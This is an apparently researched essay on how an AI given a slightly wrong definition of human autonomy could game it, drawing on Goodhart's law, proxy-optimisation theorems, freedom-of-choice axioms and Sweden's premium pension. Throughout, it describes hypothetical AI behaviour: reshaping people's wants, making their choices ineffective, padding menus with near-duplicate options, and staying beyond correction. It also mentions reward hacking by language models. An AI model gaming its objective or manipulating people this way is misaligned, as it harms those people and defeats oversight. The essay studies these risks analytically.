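# How an AI that values human autonomy slightly wrongly could satisfy that value in distorted ways

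## What does it mean to get human autonomy slightly wrong?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Much of it concerns the prospect of superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans in almost every domain. People would presumably want such a system to leave them in charge of their own lives, a condition philosophers call personal autonomy. But engineers have to write autonomy down, or train it into a machine, in some definite form, and that form may be slightly wrong.

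Suppose a superintelligence has two tasks, to keep people safe and to leave them free. It does the first very well, and nobody starves or dies in a war. A nurse decides she wants a different life. The AI offers her forty thousand positions, but nearly all of them are the same job in a different office. She votes on how her town should run, and the AI records her vote, but the vote has no effect. After some years she no longer wants to change anything, because the AI has been nudging her tastes toward whatever it can most easily supply. Nobody has forbidden her anything, and she scores very high on freedom if the AI measures it by the number of options on offer or by how often people choose without being forced.

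The scene is a thought experiment about a system that does not exist. Each odd thing in it comes from omitting a particular part of the definition of autonomy, and philosophers know these parts well.

### Three parts of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, last revised August 2025) defines autonomy, roughly, as governing oneself by acting on desires and reasons that are one's own and not simply imposed by others. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz gives an influential account of what this requires. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his conditions as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

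For asking what a machine could get wrong, it helps to regroup these conditions a little. A person needs options worth having. Her choices have to take effect. And the wants behind those choices have to be her own. (Mental abilities stand behind all of this, since someone who cannot reason can make little use of any of it.)

In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall discusses Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit through bad luck. Nobody coerces or tricks him, and his mind may work well, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms because the only choices left to him are trivial. Ten thousand more trivial choices would not make him autonomous. Wall adds that the worth of a set of options depends both on how well it serves the person's own outlook and on how good the options really are. Excellent options that do not interest her do nothing for her autonomy. An AI whose definition of freedom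 leaves out the worth of options can raise its score by multiplying trivial ones, like the nurse's forty thousand desks.

Whether a person's choices affect what happens is a separate part of autonomy. Using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, Wall imagines someone who reliably receives whatever she would have chosen but never controls whether she receives it. He also describes a person who weighs several options and picks one, not knowing that it was the only real option. On learning this, the person would judge that the choice had lacked something. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would classify the power to act on one's desires as freedom and reserve the word autonomy for the desires themselves. Here autonomy covers both.) An AI whose definition of autonomy leaves out the effect of choices can keep every choice formally open even though none of them changes what happens.

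The nurse's changed tastes show what happens when a person's wants are not their own. Wall imagines someone who reflects exceptionally well but is steered by another person's manipulation. His psychological capacities all work, yet he is still subject to someone else's will. Requiring people to endorse their wants on reflection may not solve this, because manipulation that affects a person's desires may also affect her reflections, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as standard. An AI without a sound test for whether people's wants are their own can satisfy everyone's choices by first shaping what they want.

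A designer who includes all three parts still has to take sides in unresolved disputes. Raz held that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of good things, so bad options add nothing. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong, and Wall argues that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range of options. An AI that followed Raz exactly would count it as no loss to remove every vice from the world. If Wall is right, removing them would take away some people's autonomy, even if the code had no mistakes.

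### Goodhart's law

Engineers cannot specify human autonomy directly, so they give the machine a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a count of options or a survey of how free people feel. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more precisely, as occurring when optimisation, meaning any process that pushes a score upward, destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal behind it. The paper describes four ways this happens.

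Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. It occurs when a measure equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing the option with the highest score then selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise, so the chosen option is predictably worse than its score. If an AI tried a thousand ways of organising a town and kept the one whose residents reported the most control over their lives, some of that town's lead would be real, and some would come from residents who happened to answer surveys generously. The town would probably still be a better than average place to run one's own life. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency (2019)*, an overview of open problems about AI agents that are part of the world they act on, treats it as the easiest variant to correct, because ordinary Bayesian statistics can discount a score for its expected noise.

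Extremal Goodhart occurs when an optimiser pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone checked its relationship to the goal. In ordinary life, people who make more of their own decisions plausibly govern themselves more. An AI that learned this pattern and pushed it might give everyone more than a thousand decisions a day, including how to tilt their window blinds, and leave them no time to act on any of them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The learned rule may have been a simplification that fitted the observed range well enough, as a straight line can fit a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change past some threshold, as the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

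Causal Goodhart occurs when intervening in a system breaks the relationship between a measure and what it is meant to track. Suppose complaints about interference are a fair guide to how much interference people suffer. An AI can reduce complaints by interfering less, but it can also make the complaint form so long that few people finish it. The number of complaints is then no longer a fair guide to interference. Similarly, a teacher who alters grades makes them useless as a measure of learning. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that even someone who understands the system perfectly can break the relationship in this way.

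The adversarial variant involves other agents with their own aims. Suppose the AI licenses only firms that let customers leave. A firm that wants to keep its customers could add an exit button that leads to a year of paperwork. Many such cases resemble the "cobra effect", named after a story, perhaps untrue, that officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

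For a superintelligence with a slightly wrong idea of freedom, the extremal and causal variants matter most and noise matters least, because such a system could create conditions that no human society has ever been in and could act on nearly everything it measures. *Embedded Agency* points out that the extremal variant is also hard to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

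### What happens to the part left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves theorems about one form of Goodhart's law. In its model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. True utility and cost both rise with every attribute, and a single constraint on cost determines which states of the world are feasible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot increases the proxy step by step, and in the long run it gets as close to the proxy's maximum as the constraint permits. The theorems assume nothing else about how the robot works.

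If this process settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Suppose the robot came to rest in a state where some omitted attribute was still above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does include. This would raise the proxy, so the robot had not yet reached the maximum, which contradicts the assumption that it had come to rest. This can happen even if the robot has no hostility toward the omitted attribute, because lowering any attribute the proxy ignores frees resources without reducing the proxy.

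Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell grant that an attribute at its floor need not be a disaster. Their theorem about harm requires a mathematical condition called compactness. Loosely, it means that for any chosen level of utility, and setting the floors aside, changing the attributes far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition. When it holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. When it fails, they can construct an incomplete proxy that avoids this outcome. They illustrate the harm with a model of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the proxy includes, overall utility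 ends up lower than it began.

Here is the same mechanism applied to autonomy, with invented numbers. Let *n* stand for worthwhile options, *s* for the effect of a person's choices, and *i* for independence, the degree to which her wants are her own. The three share 12 units of resources. True value is log₂(*n*·*s*·*i*), so doubling any one of them adds a point, and if any one is near zero, the total is very low. The designers forgot independence, so the AI's proxy is log₂(*n*·*s*).

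| Options *n* | Effect *s* | Independence *i* | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 5.95 | 5.95 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The starting state uses only 8 of the 12 units, so the AI can at first raise options and effect by using idle units, and the person gains exactly as much as the proxy does. Anyone who inspected the system at this stage would conclude that it worked. At (4, 4, 4), the best state available, the idle units have run out, and every further unit of options or effect has to come out of independence. The move to (5.5, 5.5, 1) raises the proxy by 0.9 but lowers true value for the person by 1.1. The last move in the table raises the proxy by another 0.2 and lowers true value by another 3.1. If the AI continues, the proxy approaches 5.17 while true value falls without limit.

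Current language models can follow a similar course in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* reports that high reward correlates with real quality early in training, but superficial features later come to dominate the score.

The example assumes that independence competes with the other two for the same 12 units. One reason to think this is fair is that people with firm wants of their own ask for things that are hard to supply. If the nurse's wants drift toward what the AI can already provide, more of her options look worthwhile to her and more of her choices succeed, without the AI having to supply anything more. The example's conclusion depends on this argument about incentives, which is not an empirical finding.

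The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that omitted attributes fall to their floors, but points out that the theorem about harm applies only if the floor is low enough, which it may not be. Suppose something in human nature kept independence from falling below 1. The AI in the table would then stop at (5.5, 5.5, 1), and the person would finish with 4.9. The incomplete proxy would have done her good, since 4.9 is more than the 4 she started with, though less than the 6 she could have had. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail with those functions too.

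He proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if the best feasible states all keep at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if the machine had never been switched on. In the illustration, a floor of 1 under independence satisfies Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance, while a floor of 0.1 satisfies both.

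Neth does not treat all proxies as bad. Finding out what people truly value takes resources, and a proxy can be the better choice when those resources are worth more than what the proxy loses. In the illustration, the loss relative to the best state is 1.1 points with the high floor and 4.2 with the low one. His results also cover only the long run and don't establish how fast the decline happens. For autonomy, the question is then how far an AI could reduce people's ownership of their wants if nothing in its objective protected that ownership. People often resist advertisers and propagandists, but there seems to be little reason to expect as much resistance to a system that understood each person's psychology in detail.

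Putting all three parts into the proxy may not be enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute humans care about and differ from human values only in how they trade one attribute against another. They prove that, where the possible states are bounded, some such proxy drives human value down to a given level if and only if the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which one attribute can rise only if another falls, contains a state that bad. Their example is a restaurant AI that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may end up sacrificing satisfaction entirely.

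The illustration behaves in the same way, and the size of the error matters a great deal. If independence gets a hundredth of its proper weight, the AI settles near (5.97, 5.97, 0.06), where true value is 1.1. If it gets a tenth, the AI settles at about (5.7, 5.7, 0.6), where true value is 4.2, slightly better than at the start.

In another of their models, Cross and colleagues suppose that designers can make the AI's values agree with human values as closely as they like, over as large a share of possible states as they like short of all of them. Some function still passes this test and has its peak at the worst possible state. An example is the human value function with a very thin spike added at its lowest point. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this proves catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely. They call the spike unnatural and expect that the most natural proxies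 would be well aligned under a strict test.

### Near misses

A value specification is a near miss if it is mostly right but wrong in a way that matters. Brian Tomasik uses the term in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, for attempts at alignment that fall just short, and he argues that these could be worse than attempts that fail by a wide margin.

The standard example of an AI with values far from human ones is an AI that maximises the number of paperclips. It has no reason to create beings that can suffer, except perhaps as a by-product. An AI with values close to human ones does have a reason to fill the world with minds, because people care about minds. If its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, it might create enormous numbers of minds with depression or other severe mental illness. Tomasik calls this scenario MisconfiguredMinds. In SignFlip, which he presents as a toy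 case, the AI represents human values perfectly except for one misplaced minus sign, so it seeks the worst possible outcome, and the result is worse the more exactly the designers specified their values.

Small versions of this happen without AI. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff, advising a colleague about a fraudulent email, typed "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A reply of gibberish would have been harmless. Tomasik suggests that the danger from near misses is close to zero if nobody does any alignment research, zero if the research succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between.

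Part of this argument applies to autonomy. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose score depends on human choices needs living people to make those choices for as long as it runs. It would protect them, possibly multiply them, and keep them in whatever condition scores best. This assumes that the AI's control lasts, that nobody can correct it, and that its measure requires living people rather than a substitute that is easier to provide.

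The near miss is worse only if life in that condition is also worse than what the wide miss leaves, which is most likely no human life at all. This is easier to accept for torment than for lost autonomy. The nurse is safe, well fed and fairly content. Many people would call her life diminished, but few would say she would be better off dead. A near miss on autonomy therefore looks worse than extinction only if it also brings misery, or if something like a flipped sign makes the AI oppose autonomy.

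Tomasik is unsure whether a near-miss AI would even cause more suffering than a paperclip maximiser. A paperclip maximiser might run simulations of minds in agony as part of its work, with no inhibition against doing so, while a near-miss AI might at least avoid the very worst pain. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create much less of it. He has no firm opinion on which kind of AI is more dangerous overall.

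### When small errors stay small

A sceptic can accept this mathematics but deny that it describes any AI people will build. The theorems concern unlimited optimisation in worlds where attributes compete for the same resources. If the AI optimises only weakly, or if the attributes do not compete, a small error may do no harm.

The table supports the point about weak optimisation, since an AI that stopped at (4, 4, 4) would have brought only benefits. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that judge outcomes and ignore how the AI reached them. They ask how much information about human preferences such an objective must contain for a very capable AI to pursue it safely. Under their conditions the amount is prohibitive, because any particular good outcome may turn out to be unreachable, so the designer must also specify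 a vast list of fallbacks. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and competence causes the harm. But they also prove a general result about weak optimisation, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, there is some objective, and some limited degree of optimisation, that leaves people better off than before.

Marklund and colleagues reach the pessimistic half of this conclusion by assuming that we can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. That is a strong assumption, because human preferences plainly generalise. They relax it by considering clusters of similar outcomes and argue that the problem remains, but leave a fuller treatment to later work.

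How much optimisation is too much depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation as Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If huge errors are much more common than that, and the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, then among the top-scoring cases a higher score goes with a worse outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They also identify a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and more optimisation keeps improving the outcome.

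Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance which case applies to human autonomy. Learning the distribution of the errors would require an exact description of the goal, and anyone who had that would not need a proxy. They conclude that developers cannot predict the point at which optimisation turns harmful and should stop well short of it. This much is hard to dispute. They also call the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along every dimension that the proxy does not constrain. That claim is a judgment, since the proofs cover only particular families of distributions and nobody has measured the tails of human values.

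Competition between attributes also matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that increasing any attribute uses limited resources, which eventually forces trade-offs, and they show that a robot can avoid the harm by leaving the omitted attributes unchanged. In the real world, omitted attributes often escape harm anyway because they improve along with the others. Teaching a girl to read gives her more options and more say over her life, and it usually gives her firmer opinions of her own too. As long as an AI has no way to increase options and effect without also increasing independence, a proxy that counts only the first two will promote all three, and small errors will stay within a margin of safety.

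That margin shrinks as an AI becomes more capable. A school can hardly give children more real options without also changing how they think for themselves, but a system that could adjust a person's options and tastes separately would not have this difficulty. A more capable AI should also be better at learning what people mean by freedom, so its errors may shrink too. Whether they would shrink as fast as the margin is an empirical question that these theorems don't settle.

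## What goes wrong if freedom is measured by counting options?

An AI that counted options would record the nurse's forty thousand desk jobs as a great success. Counting follows from three assumptions about freedom that look nearly harmless, even though it seems too crude a proxy for a careful designer to choose.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists call the options open to a person at one time an opportunity set, or a menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to decide which of two menus offers more freedom. They proposed three axioms:

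1. Any two menus with only one option offer equal freedom, because neither leaves the person anything to choose.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom, or whether they tie.

In a town with a red bus, a blue bus and a train, the first axiom implies that the train alone offers as much freedom as the blue bus alone. By the third axiom, adding the red bus to both menus preserves the tie, so the train and the red bus offer exactly as much freedom as the blue bus and the red bus. Repeating these steps with other pairs of single options shows that all three two-option menus tie. The second axiom then ranks every pair above every single option. Finally, because the two buses together offer more freedom than the red bus alone, adding the train to both menus shows that all three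 vehicles offer more freedom than the red bus and the train, so the menus are ranked only by how many options they contain.

The argument extends to menus of any size, because swapping their options one at a time doesn't break a tie. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) gives a full proof. An AI that accepted the axioms would rate 40,000 near-identical desk jobs above 39,000 different careers. It could also raise the count without creating any jobs, by listing the same job once with the chair facing north and again with it facing south.

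Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend any of this. They called counting a naive principle, and van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they saw the theorem as a sort of impossibility result, a sign that at least one axiom has to go. They suspected the third, because it ignores how closely a new option resembles those already on the menu. (Their own example has cars where this one has buses.)

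Foster mostly blames the first axiom. He weakens the second so that it requires only that an extra option not reduce freedom, and the third so that adding an option to two menus may make them equally free when one was freer before. These changes also allow rankings that count options only up to a cap, or that treat all menus as equally free. But every ranking that remains still depends only on the number of options, because the first axiom rules out any difference in quality between one option and another. With a cap of a hundred, the AI would stop at a hundred options, but all hundred could still be desks.

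Both diagnoses seem right. The third axiom lets duplicates count, and the first lets worthless options count. Foster adds that the theorem describes what someone can do with very little information. Someone who knows only that the options are distinct can do little except count them. A capable AI would know far more, so the natural fix is to let it use that knowledge.

### Using people's preferences

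Economists have proposed several such repairs, but not as objectives for an AI, so the ways of gaming their measures described here are extrapolations from the definitions and do not come from their papers.

Sen objected that counting options ignores what the person wants. It is odd to say that someone who must choose among three options she finds bad, awful and gruesome is as free as someone with three she finds superb. Foster sets out the simplest measure that uses preferences, which ranks each set of options by the option the person likes best. In his example, a graduate called Jill most wants to be a civil engineer. By this measure she is as free when engineering is the only job open to her as when she can pick it from a wide range. An AI using this measure could therefore work out what each person likes best, supply it, and remove every other option to save money. If the favourite was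 expensive, the AI could try to change the person's taste instead. The measure also leaves out how a choice comes about, which Sen cares about too.

Foster describes other measures that combine quality with quantity. One averages two numbers: how many options the menu has, and how many of all possible options its best one equals or beats in the person's ranking. Suppose the nurse ranks a hundred possible jobs. A menu with only her favourite scores (100 + 1)/2, or 50.5. A menu of the sixty jobs she likes least scores (60 + 60)/2, or 60. If good jobs are expensive to create, an AI on a limited budget would take away her favourite and give her the bottom sixty. A designer can prevent this by ranking menus on quality first and using the count only to break ties, but the AI would then have a reason to add bad jobs to the menu once it included her favourite.

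Van Hees's more basic objection to this approach is that preferences may help determine how valuable a person's freedom is without determining how much of it she has. For example, a prisoner does not become freer by coming to love her cell.

In later work, Pattanaik and Xu considered the preferences a reasonable person might have, regardless of what the person choosing actually wants. This protects Jill's other occupations, since a reasonable person might want to teach. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential to a menu if removing it would reduce the person's freedom. On the reasonable-person approach, an option is essential if a reasonable person might rank it best on the menu.

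The result then depends on which preferences count as reasonable. If a reasonable person may prefer blue to red, both buses are essential and duplicates count again. Foster shows that a measure of this kind reduces to plain counting when the set of preferences includes every possible ordering, and to the best-option measure when it includes only one. An AI could find the most trivial differences that a reasonable person might care about and create options that differ only in those ways. It could also offer the nurse forty thousand jobs that would each strongly appeal to some other reasonable person, but none that interests her.

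Counting essential options can also produce circular rankings. Puppe and Xu show this for a rule that pools two menus and ranks higher the one that contributes more of the pool's essential options. Their example is abstract, but it can be put in terms of transport. Every reasonable person would rather take the train than any of three buses, but some would rather cycle or walk than take the train. When there is no train, each bus is some reasonable person's first choice. The rule then ranks the three buses above cycling and walking, by three essential options to two, and ranks cycling and walking above the train, by two to one. But it ranks the train above the buses, by one to zero, because no bus is anybody's first choice when the train is available. An AI that always moved people to the higher-ranked menu could go round this circle forever, recording an improvement at every step.

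### Rewarding diversity

A more direct answer to the problem of the two buses is to score a menu by how different its options are. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing menus by the range their options span. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, analyse a rule that ranks menus only by their two most dissimilar options. In their example, a menu of walking and taking the train is as diverse as one that also includes cycling and driving, which they admit is somewhat counterintuitive. Van Hees points out that, by measures like these, people who may express only the two most extreme opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express the opinions in between. An AI that maximised such a score could offer the nurse life as a hermit or life in a barracks, and remove everything in between.

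Pattanaik and Xu later tried sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups, so that the two buses count once. But their rule doesn't allow for degrees of similarity, so, as van Hees points out, a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine. An AI could exploit this by producing options just different enough to fall into separate groups.

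Van Hees tried to solve this with exact distances between options, and found that some very natural requirements contradict one another. He kept the first axiom and weakened the third. He defined the distance from an option to a menu as its distance to the nearest option on that menu. If two menus offer equal freedom, adding the same new option to both adds more freedom to the menu it is further from. If one menu already offers more freedom, it still does after the addition, as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu.

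Four holidays in Greece, lasting one, two, three and four weeks, are enough to produce the contradiction. By the first axiom, one week alone ties with four weeks alone. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so adding it to both puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}. Two weeks is equally far from both of these menus, so adding it leaves {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}. But if two weeks is added to the original tie first and three weeks second, the same reasoning puts {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3}. Measuring distance to the furthest option on the menu, rather than the nearest, leads to a similar contradiction.

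Some measures of diversity escape these results. Bervoets and Gravel describe one, by Nehring and Puppe, that adds up the value of every attribute that at least one option has. But somebody must first list the attributes and weight them. Any attribute left off the list is exposed to the process that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, in which an optimiser depletes whatever its proxy omits. The philosopher Ian Carter, whom van Hees cites, denies that diversity affects how free a person is. Even so, measuring attributes is an improvement, because an AI with a rich list of them would be much harder to satisfy with desks than one that only counted options.

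### When extra options do harm

Under nearly all these measures, a new option can never reduce freedom. Puppe and Xu describe this assumption as uncontroversial, but it is less obvious that a new option can never reduce autonomy.

Raz pairs the man in the pit, who has only trivial choices, with a woman hunted by a fierce animal on a small desert island. Her choices matter enormously, since one mistake would kill her, but she can never think about anything except staying alive. Raz concludes that an adequate range must include both small choices and ones that shape a life, and that variety matters more than number. Someone choosing among hundreds of identical houses has hardly any choice compared with someone choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs. An AI that followed Raz would have little reason to keep adding options once the range was adequate. But it would still have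 to decide what counts as adequate, which requires the judgments of worth that counting was supposed to avoid.

Gerald Dworkin went further in "Is More Choice Better Than Less?" (1982), arguing that deciding takes time and effort and makes the person who decides responsible for the result. Before prenatal testing, a child's genetic disorder was bad luck. Once a test exists, other people can blame parents for declining it and may press them to choose "responsibly". Parents who would have preferred never to face the decision can no longer avoid it.

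The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also argues that an option can make people worse off even if they never take it. Suppose a difficult computer game had a side corridor, always in view, that led past every enemy to the prize. A player who never entered it might still enjoy the game less, because she would know she could have skipped each hard fight. He also imagines a devil who ruins someone's life only by offering wishes that the victim always turns down. He asks whether it is kind to offer people choices that they will certainly get wrong, though he doubts that anyone is wise enough to know when to choose for them.

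One reply is that people can ignore options they do not want, so a nurse who likes her present job need not be bothered by 39,999 others. This is correct for an ideal reasoner, as Yudkowsky accepts, because such a reasoner can always carry on as before. It also works well enough for ordinary people when they can recognise an unwanted option at a glance and nobody else cares whether they take it, as with supermarket aisles they never visit.

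The reply fails when a person has to examine an option to learn that she does not want it. If one of the forty thousand jobs would suit the nurse, she has to read descriptions of the others to find it, or trust someone to read them for her. The reply fails in Dworkin's cases because other people respond to the fact that she could have chosen differently. In the computer game, having the shortcut available changes what the player is doing, so she cannot carry on as before. The reply also fails when a bad option looks like a good one and somebody profits from the confusion. An AI could filter the jobs for the nurse and spare her most of the searching, but whoever designs the filter would then have a great deal of influence over what she chooses.

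### The Swedish premium pension

Sweden has tried giving a whole population a very large number of options. Its premium pension, a compulsory part of the state system, puts 2.5 per cent of each worker's pensionable income into an individual account. In 2000 the state invited savers to choose where to invest this money, and it let any fund take part that met European Union requirements. There were 450 funds at launch according to the Swedish government's *Pilot study of possible structural changes* (2017), or 465 according to Anderson's *Choices in the Premium Pension System* (2024). By 2017 there were 867.

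Many of these funds differed no more than red and blue buses. In preliminary research for the government's study, Anders Stenkrona found that seven broad types of investment could explain 90 to 93 per cent of the variation in the funds' past results. Counting options would have shown freedom almost doubling in seventeen years. It would also have missed a real restriction on savers, who until 2009 could not go back to the state's default fund once they had chosen their own funds.

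The state and the fund companies advertised heavily at the launch, and 67 per cent of the 4.4 million savers made an active choice. The economists Henrik Cronqvist, Richard Thaler and Frank Yu followed all 7.3 million people who saved in the system up to 2016 (Oxford Law Blogs, *When Nudges Are Forever*, 2018). Among new savers, the share choosing actively fell to 18 per cent in 2001 and 1 per cent in 2016, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*. Most people who had chosen did not follow up closely. About 1.1 million of the original choosers had made no new choice by 2017. In a survey for the government's study, only 13 per cent of those who had picked funds said they had felt well informed at the time, and fewer than half knew which funds they had.

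Savers may value being able to leave a fund even if they never do, so low use does not prove that the options were worthless. But only 13 per cent of people who chose their own funds have beaten the default over the long term, according to European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden’s premium pension system outperform AP7*, an account of an official report on 2025. In 2025 alone, about half of those who chose their own funds beat the default. Average returns were lower for people who switched funds more often.

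The comparison makes the default fund look somewhat better than it is, because since 2010 the fund has borrowed to invest more in shares and has therefore gained especially from rising markets. The Swedish Pensions Agency (2025) found that 90.6 per cent of savers who chose their own funds had still met the system's target for returns, against 99.1 per cent of those in the default. Returns also don't measure autonomy, since people who choose for themselves may reasonably want something other than the highest return, such as less risk or no investment in oil companies.

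The long menu also attracted people who wanted to choose funds for savers. Since nearly everyone who had worked in Sweden had an account, telephone salespeople could find customers by calling numbers in the phone book. By 2015, about 600,000 savers were using paid advisers to manage their premium pensions. After the authorities stopped advisers from switching large numbers of clients between funds at once, the big advisory firms set up their own funds and moved their clients into them.

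Some fund companies were criminal. Falcon Funds, based in Malta, raised money partly by hacking savers' electronic identities, and SEK 1.2 billion was still missing in 2017. The government's study put the number of victims at about 22,000. Greenberg Traurig (2025), the law firm that won a €107 million award for the Swedish Pensions Agency in London, puts it at more than 46,000. European Pensions' *Success for Swedish Pensions Agency as Allra loses appeal* reports that a separate fraud at the fund company Allra affected 100,000 savers and led to prison sentences. The designers had expected informed savers to drive out bad funds by leaving them. But a month after Allra's auditor reported the company to the authorities, only 32 per cent of those who had held its funds at the start of the year had left.

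The number of funds was only one cause of these frauds. Half of the funds were outside Swedish supervision, and nobody had clear overall responsibility for the platform. A state that checked every fund carefully could presumably have offered hundreds of honest ones. Sweden's new Fund Selection Agency began work in 2022 and is gradually replacing the open platform with funds that it vets, although about 500 funds were still on offer in 2024. The agency notes that the new range must by law still give savers freedom of choice. When it selected ten funds that invest in small Swedish companies, the average fee in that category fell by 42 per cent, according to its *Procurement report* (2026). In another category it chose fourteen, and its official Erik Fransson told the pensions magazine IPE that the agency wanted a large number but had to limit it to keep the quality high. This approach is close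 to Raz's idea of an adequate range, and it depends on officials who are willing to judge which funds are good.

### Choice overload

The government's study suggests that the number of funds may have put off even people who wanted to choose. It cites an experiment that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, in which a shop displayed either 24 kinds of jam or six. The larger display attracted 60 per cent of customers and the smaller one 40 per cent, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. Psychologists call this choice overload.

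The Swedish figures are weak evidence for it. Active choice among new savers collapsed between 2000 and 2001, just as the advertising faded. That was probably too soon for growth in the number of funds to explain much of the drop. At the launch, a majority of savers had also made an active choice from a menu of more than 400 funds.

Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 63 experimental conditions with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero. The average stayed near zero when they kept only studies in which people had no prior preferences and no time pressure. But results varied considerably between studies, and in some, larger menus helped people.

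Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found more support for choice overload in 99 observations covering 7,202 people. The overall effect was significant once the researchers accounted for four conditions: how complex the options were, how difficult the task was, how unsure people were of their own preferences, and what they were trying to do.

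These two reviews can be reconciled, because an average near zero can result from harm in some settings and benefit in others. Such an average does not support a general rule that more options are worse. Scheibehenne and his colleagues had earlier tested several possible triggers of overload directly. The British Psychological Society reports that most of their experiments produced no overload, and that only having to justify one's choice increased it. This fits Dworkin's argument fairly well, since people who must justify a choice are answerable for it.

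The larger jam display had 24 items, so experiments like this provide little evidence about a menu of forty thousand jobs. The conditions that Chernev and colleagues identified are probably a better guide to what would happen to the nurse. An AI that scored itself by the number of options would have no reason to make the jobs easy to compare, or to help her find out what she wants.

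## What goes wrong if an AI maximises people's control over outcomes?

Counting a person's options leaves out whether choosing one of them changes anything. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control, called empowerment, that takes this into account. Researchers have since trained AI assistants to raise other people's empowerment, and Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that a safe AI needs little else. But an AI that tried hard to raise empowerment would favour people who could do almost anything but never settled on anything in particular.

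### Control measured in bits

Empowerment, as a technical term, is an attempt to measure how prepared someone is. This is narrower than the everyday sense of giving people confidence or authority. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

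The number comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, treat the world as a channel, rather like a telephone line. A person puts information into the world by acting, and gets it back by perceiving what happens later. Her empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information it could carry. Let A stand for her actions, S for the later state and H for uncertainty, measured in bits:

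empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

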